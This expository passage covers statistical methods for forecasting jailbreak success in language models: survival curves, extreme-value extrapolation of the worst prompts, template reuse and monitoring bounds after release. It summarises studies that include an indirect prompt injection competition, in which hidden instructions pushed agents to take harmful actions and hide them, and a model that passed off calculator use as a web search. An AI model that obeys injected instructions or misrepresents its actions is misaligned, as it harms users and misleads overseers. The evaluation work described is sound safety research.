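Many red teams stop working on a prompt once it breaks, and give up on others after different numbers of attempts. Medical researchers have similarly incomplete data when patients leave a study before it ends, and they handle it with survival curves. For a red team, the curve shows the share of prompts still unbroken after each attempt. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, takes the share of still-unbroken prompts that break at each attempt, subtracts it from 1, and multiplies the results together.

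Suppose 20 of 100 prompts break within ten attempts. The red team then runs out of time for 40 of the remaining 80, and four of the other 40 break by the 100th attempt. Dividing the 24 broken prompts by 100 gives an ASR@100 of 24%, but this treats the 40 abandoned prompts as if they had survived 100 attempts. Multiplying the 80% that survived ten attempts by the 90% survival rate among the 40 prompts tested further gives a survival curve value of 72%, or an ASR@100 of 28%.

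The same records are enough to fit a beta distribution. A prompt that first broke on attempt t contributes B(α + 1, β + t − 1)/B(α, β) to the likelihood, and a prompt that survived all n of its attempts contributes B(α, β + n)/B(α, β). The red team can stop attacking a prompt once it breaks and still forecast ASR@N, although it learns less about how often that prompt works.

A survival curve can also describe attackers who adapt, because it doesn't require θ to stay constant. But extending the curve past the last attempt requires a model of how they improve. The curve also assumes that the prompts a red team gives up on are no harder than the unbroken prompts it keeps trying. If the team drops prompts that look hopeless, the estimated ASR@N will be too high.

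## Forecasting the worst prompts and total successes in deployment

Forecasts of ASR@N depend mainly on prompts that hardly ever work, while forecasts of the worst prompt depend on the few that work far more often than the rest. A red team may never have seen one of those few. If one prompt in a million is exceptionally strong, a test of 1,000 random prompts has a 0.1% chance of including one, while a deployment that receives a million different prompts has a 63% chance.

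The mean rate and the VMR don't show how strong the worst prompt is. In the earlier mixture, where 5% of prompts work, the worst one works 20% of the time. Under the beta distribution with the same mean and VMR, one prompt in a million works more than about 89% of the time. The mixture could also contain one prompt in a million that always works. Adding it would raise the mean from 1% to 1.0001% and the VMR at 100 attempts from 19.80 to 19.81, which no red team would notice.

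The test supports a weak bound. If none of 1,000 random prompts has a success probability above 10%, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of prompts that do. That still allows up to 3,000 such prompts in a million. A more precise forecast needs an assumption about how fast success probabilities rise towards the upper end of the distribution.

### A line through the ten strongest prompts

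Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take their assumption from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three distributions. The method assumes that it is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially. It has five steps:

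1. Estimate θ for each of m test prompts. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability.
2. Turn each θ into a score, ψ = −log(−log θ). The score rises with θ but has no upper limit, whereas θ can't exceed 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note the share S of test prompts that score at least as high as each of them.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points. The slope a is negative.
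5. To forecast the worst of n prompts, set S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert back with θ = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

A straight line in these units means every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log θ by the same factor. Suppose the line from a test of 1,000 prompts passes through θ = 1/10,000 for the top 1% of prompts and θ = 1/1,000 for the top 0.1%. In base 10, −log θ falls from 4 to 3, so the factor is 3/4. The forecast continues as follows.

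| Worst prompt in | −log₁₀ θ | θ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

The forecast for the worst prompt in a million is sensitive to the last point. It would be about 15% if the line passed through 1 in 500 for the top 0.1%.

### Three forecasts and their errors

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast results for much larger sets. The target models, all now old, were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

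They forecast three risks. Worst-query risk is the highest θ among the n deployment prompts. Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose θ exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one success when each of the n prompts gets one attempt. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all of the scores, an approach they call the log-normal method. The table gives the average error in powers of ten.

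| Risk | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been off by a factor of thousands. The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal method did so in 72%. How often a method underestimates the risk matters more for safety than its average error. The log-normal method does badly because the shape of its fitted distribution depends almost entirely on the many ordinary prompts in the test, rather than the few strong ones.

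These errors look worse than they would for a typical jailbreak measurement because, to save computing, the researchers usually calculated the probability of one exact harmful sentence. That probability is tiny even when the model would often give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew at least 100 responses per prompt and counted those containing a key piece of information. The average error for the worst prompt in up to 10,000 fell to 0.17, or a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47, or a factor of 3, when assuming that the worst test prompt would remain the worst. When the strongest test prompt worked less than half the time but the strongest deployment prompt worked more than half the time, the method correctly forecast this in 75% of cases.

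Aggregate risk depends less on the tail than the other two do, because with one attempt on each random prompt, it depends only on the mean success rate μ. The tail matters only because rare strong prompts may contribute much of μ, and a small test will usually miss them.

### How far the line can go

The largest extrapolation in these experiments is about a thousandfold, from 100 prompts to 90,000. The ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 prompts span one power of ten, from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and a forecast for a billion prompts extends the line through those scores by another six powers of ten. Nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far, although Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasts for billions of queries need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

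Noise in the estimates of θ can also make the forecast too high. In the 5% mixture, a test of 1,000 prompts contains about 50 that work 20% of the time. With 100 attempts on each, the ten highest observed rates will typically range from about 23% to 29% by chance alone. Extending a line through them to the worst prompt in a million gives about 46%, although the true rate is 20%. More attempts on those ten prompts would help, but only if the evaluator discards the results used to select them.

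Estimating a small θ takes many attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. If the unsafe version is 50 times as likely as the real model to write a particular harmful response, that response counts as 1/50 of a success. The average count across all sampled responses is an unbiased estimate of θ. On five small open models, the method used a tenth to a twentieth as many responses as ordinary sampling to get matching results, and 500 responses were enough to estimate a θ of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models.

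Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to the model Phi-4, θ rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most successful wording. The worst prompt in a deployment may therefore be an ordinary request that happens to be worded effectively. The researchers also split the rewordings at random into a test set (30%) and a deployment set (70%), and accurately forecast the worst prompt in the deployment set from the test set. This was an easy forecast, because nearly every request had versions in both sets and the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set.

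In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate tail probabilities in stages instead of extrapolating. They sample random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, generate variations whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeat. If each stage keeps one prompt in ten, four stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. They applied this method to overlong and repetitive responses, where severity rises gradually. It would probably work less well for jailbreaks, because flat refusals look much alike. Their estimates also changed substantially with the prompt distribution, so a tail probability applies to a particular model and prompt distribution, not to the model alone.

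The line through the top ten depends on the same thing. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from one distribution, and they did not test attackers who adapt to the model's responses.

### When many people use the same template

The total number of successes in a deployment depends on how often people reuse a prompt. Suppose attackers use 1,000 templates in a month, each 1,000 times. The templates are independent draws from a pool in which one in a thousand works, and a working template succeeds on 1% of tries. The expected total is 1,000 × 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10 successes.

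The actual number of successes depends mostly on how many working templates are in use. There is a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of one, an 18% chance of two and an 8% chance of more, and each working template adds about ten successes. The number of successes per template has a mean of 0.01 and a variance of 0.11, so the variance-to-mean ratio (VMR) is about 11. The intraclass correlation ρ is only 0.01, but with 1,000 uses per template the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ is still about 11.

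| | Poisson | Shared templates |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes | 10 | 10 |
| VMR | 1 | 11 |
| Chance of no success | 0.005% | 37% |
| Chance of 30 or more | 1 in 4 million | 5% |

A developer with enough staff to investigate 20 incidents a month would almost never fall behind under the Poisson model. If prompts shared templates, the developer would sometimes have no incidents to investigate and sometimes have 30 at once.

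Uneven use of templates makes the total even less predictable. If one template accounts for half of the million tries, the expected total is still 10, but the VMR rises to about 2,500. That template has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, and if it works, it succeeds about 5,000 times, which contributes half of the expected total. Real attackers would make such large totals more likely by switching to a template once they hear that it works.

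### What a quiet month proves

Suppose the month passes without a success. A template that works on 1% of tries has only a 0.004% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row, so the developer can be almost certain that none of these 1,000 templates works that often. If attackers keep using the same templates, the next month should also pass without a success.

If they switch to 1,000 new templates, the expected total is 10 again and the chance of at least one success is 63%. The quiet month is weak evidence that the pool contains no working templates, because it had a 37% chance of happening even if one template in a thousand works. It cuts the odds of that rate by a factor of only 2.7. Under the Poisson model, the same month would cut the odds of a rate of ten successes a month by a factor of 22,000. With new templates each month, the chance of seeing only quiet months falls to 5% after three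 months.

The 95% upper bound on the expected number of successes in a month therefore depends heavily on the assumption. If all million tries are independent, the bound is 3. If working templates succeed on 1% of tries, the rule of three applies to the 1,000 templates, so up to three of them could work and the bound is 30. If a working template might succeed every time, the bound is about 3,000.

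### Whether attacks work in more than one place

The example assumes that each template works or fails independently of the others and that its users all attack one model in similar circumstances. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition that tested how far attacks carry over. Participants hid instructions in emails, files or web pages that an AI agent would read. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final response.

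The competition tested 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved software tools, 15 coding and 8 operating a computer through its screen. Excluding duplicates, 464 people made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would probably succeed less often, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the model take.

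The organisers then selected 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them again on all 13 models and two others. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had worked worked again. As shown earlier, the chance of a second success after a first is μ + ρ(1 − μ). If we treat each attack text as a prompt, a repeat rate of 50% for Opus 4.5, which has a μ of 0.5%, implies a ρ of about 0.5. This estimate is rough because the selected attacks weren't a random sample of successes and each got only one new attempt per model.

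Attacks transferred much more often from more resistant models to weaker ones than the reverse. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer with a resistant model can therefore be somewhat reassured when attacks borrowed from weaker models fail, but it has not tested the attacks that matter most.

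The evidence on scenarios is less direct. Dziemian and colleagues compared the wording of successful attacks and found five groups of near-identical texts that each worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group had 63 attacks, all from one participant, and covered 21 scenarios and nine models. The five groups contain 117 attacks, so most successful attacks belonged to none of them. The comparison leaves out failed attacks, so it doesn't show how many scenarios the same texts failed to break. But when nearly the same text works in 21 scenarios, those scenarios are a poor substitute for 21 independent tests. Sampling attack templates and trying each in several scenarios would give a more reliable bound.

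### Updating the bound after release

After release, a developer can observe which prompts attackers choose. Suppose 1,000 random templates failed before release, and attackers then try 10,000 new ones once each without a reported success. If both sets come from the same population and the monitor catches every success, the upper bound on the success rate falls from 0.3% to 3/11,000, or 0.027%. If the monitor catches only half of the successes, the new templates count as 5,000 and the bound is 0.05%. If attackers' templates also differ from the red team's, the developer should leave out the earlier 1,000, and the bound rises to 3/5,000, or 0.06%.

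In the shared-template example, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of failures raises about 1,000 false alarms a month, while real successes average ten. Grouping the flags by template helps identify the templates that work. If false alarms are independent, a template that never works gets about one flag a month, and a working one gets about 11. A developer who investigates every template with at least seven flags would find a working one 92% of the time, and would investigate one that never works about once a year. This method fails if the monitor makes the same mistake on every use of a particular template, or if the developer can't recognise rewordings of one template.

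Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic as an early warning, since it can rise before anyone has succeeded. Regular updates would also reduce how far the line must be extrapolated.

Monitoring also lets developers check their earlier forecasts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed conversations from earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next response. They used the share of bad responses as a forecast and compared it with the rate in real traffic after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000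 and the measured rate was 35.2, mainly because the test environment differed from the real one. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, the forecasts did no better than assuming that nothing would change, although they were closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least half.

The conversations came from ordinary users, so the results are weak evidence about determined attackers. OpenAI also estimates that they don't cover behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A behavior at that rate would still occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages.

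A long period without observed misbehavior can become a poor guide to current risk. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehavior varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. A developer should give earlier months less weight, or restart the count, after the model, its safeguards or its tools change.

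Many developers can't collect the necessary counts. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, gathered obstacles for NIST from three workshops and 87 papers. There are no agreed standards for what to measure, and incident databases use different criteria. One participant complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. A model's developer often doesn't know how other companies use the model in their products. Privacy commitments can stop those companies from sharing their logs, so each company may see only a few uses of a template that attackers are trying across many products.
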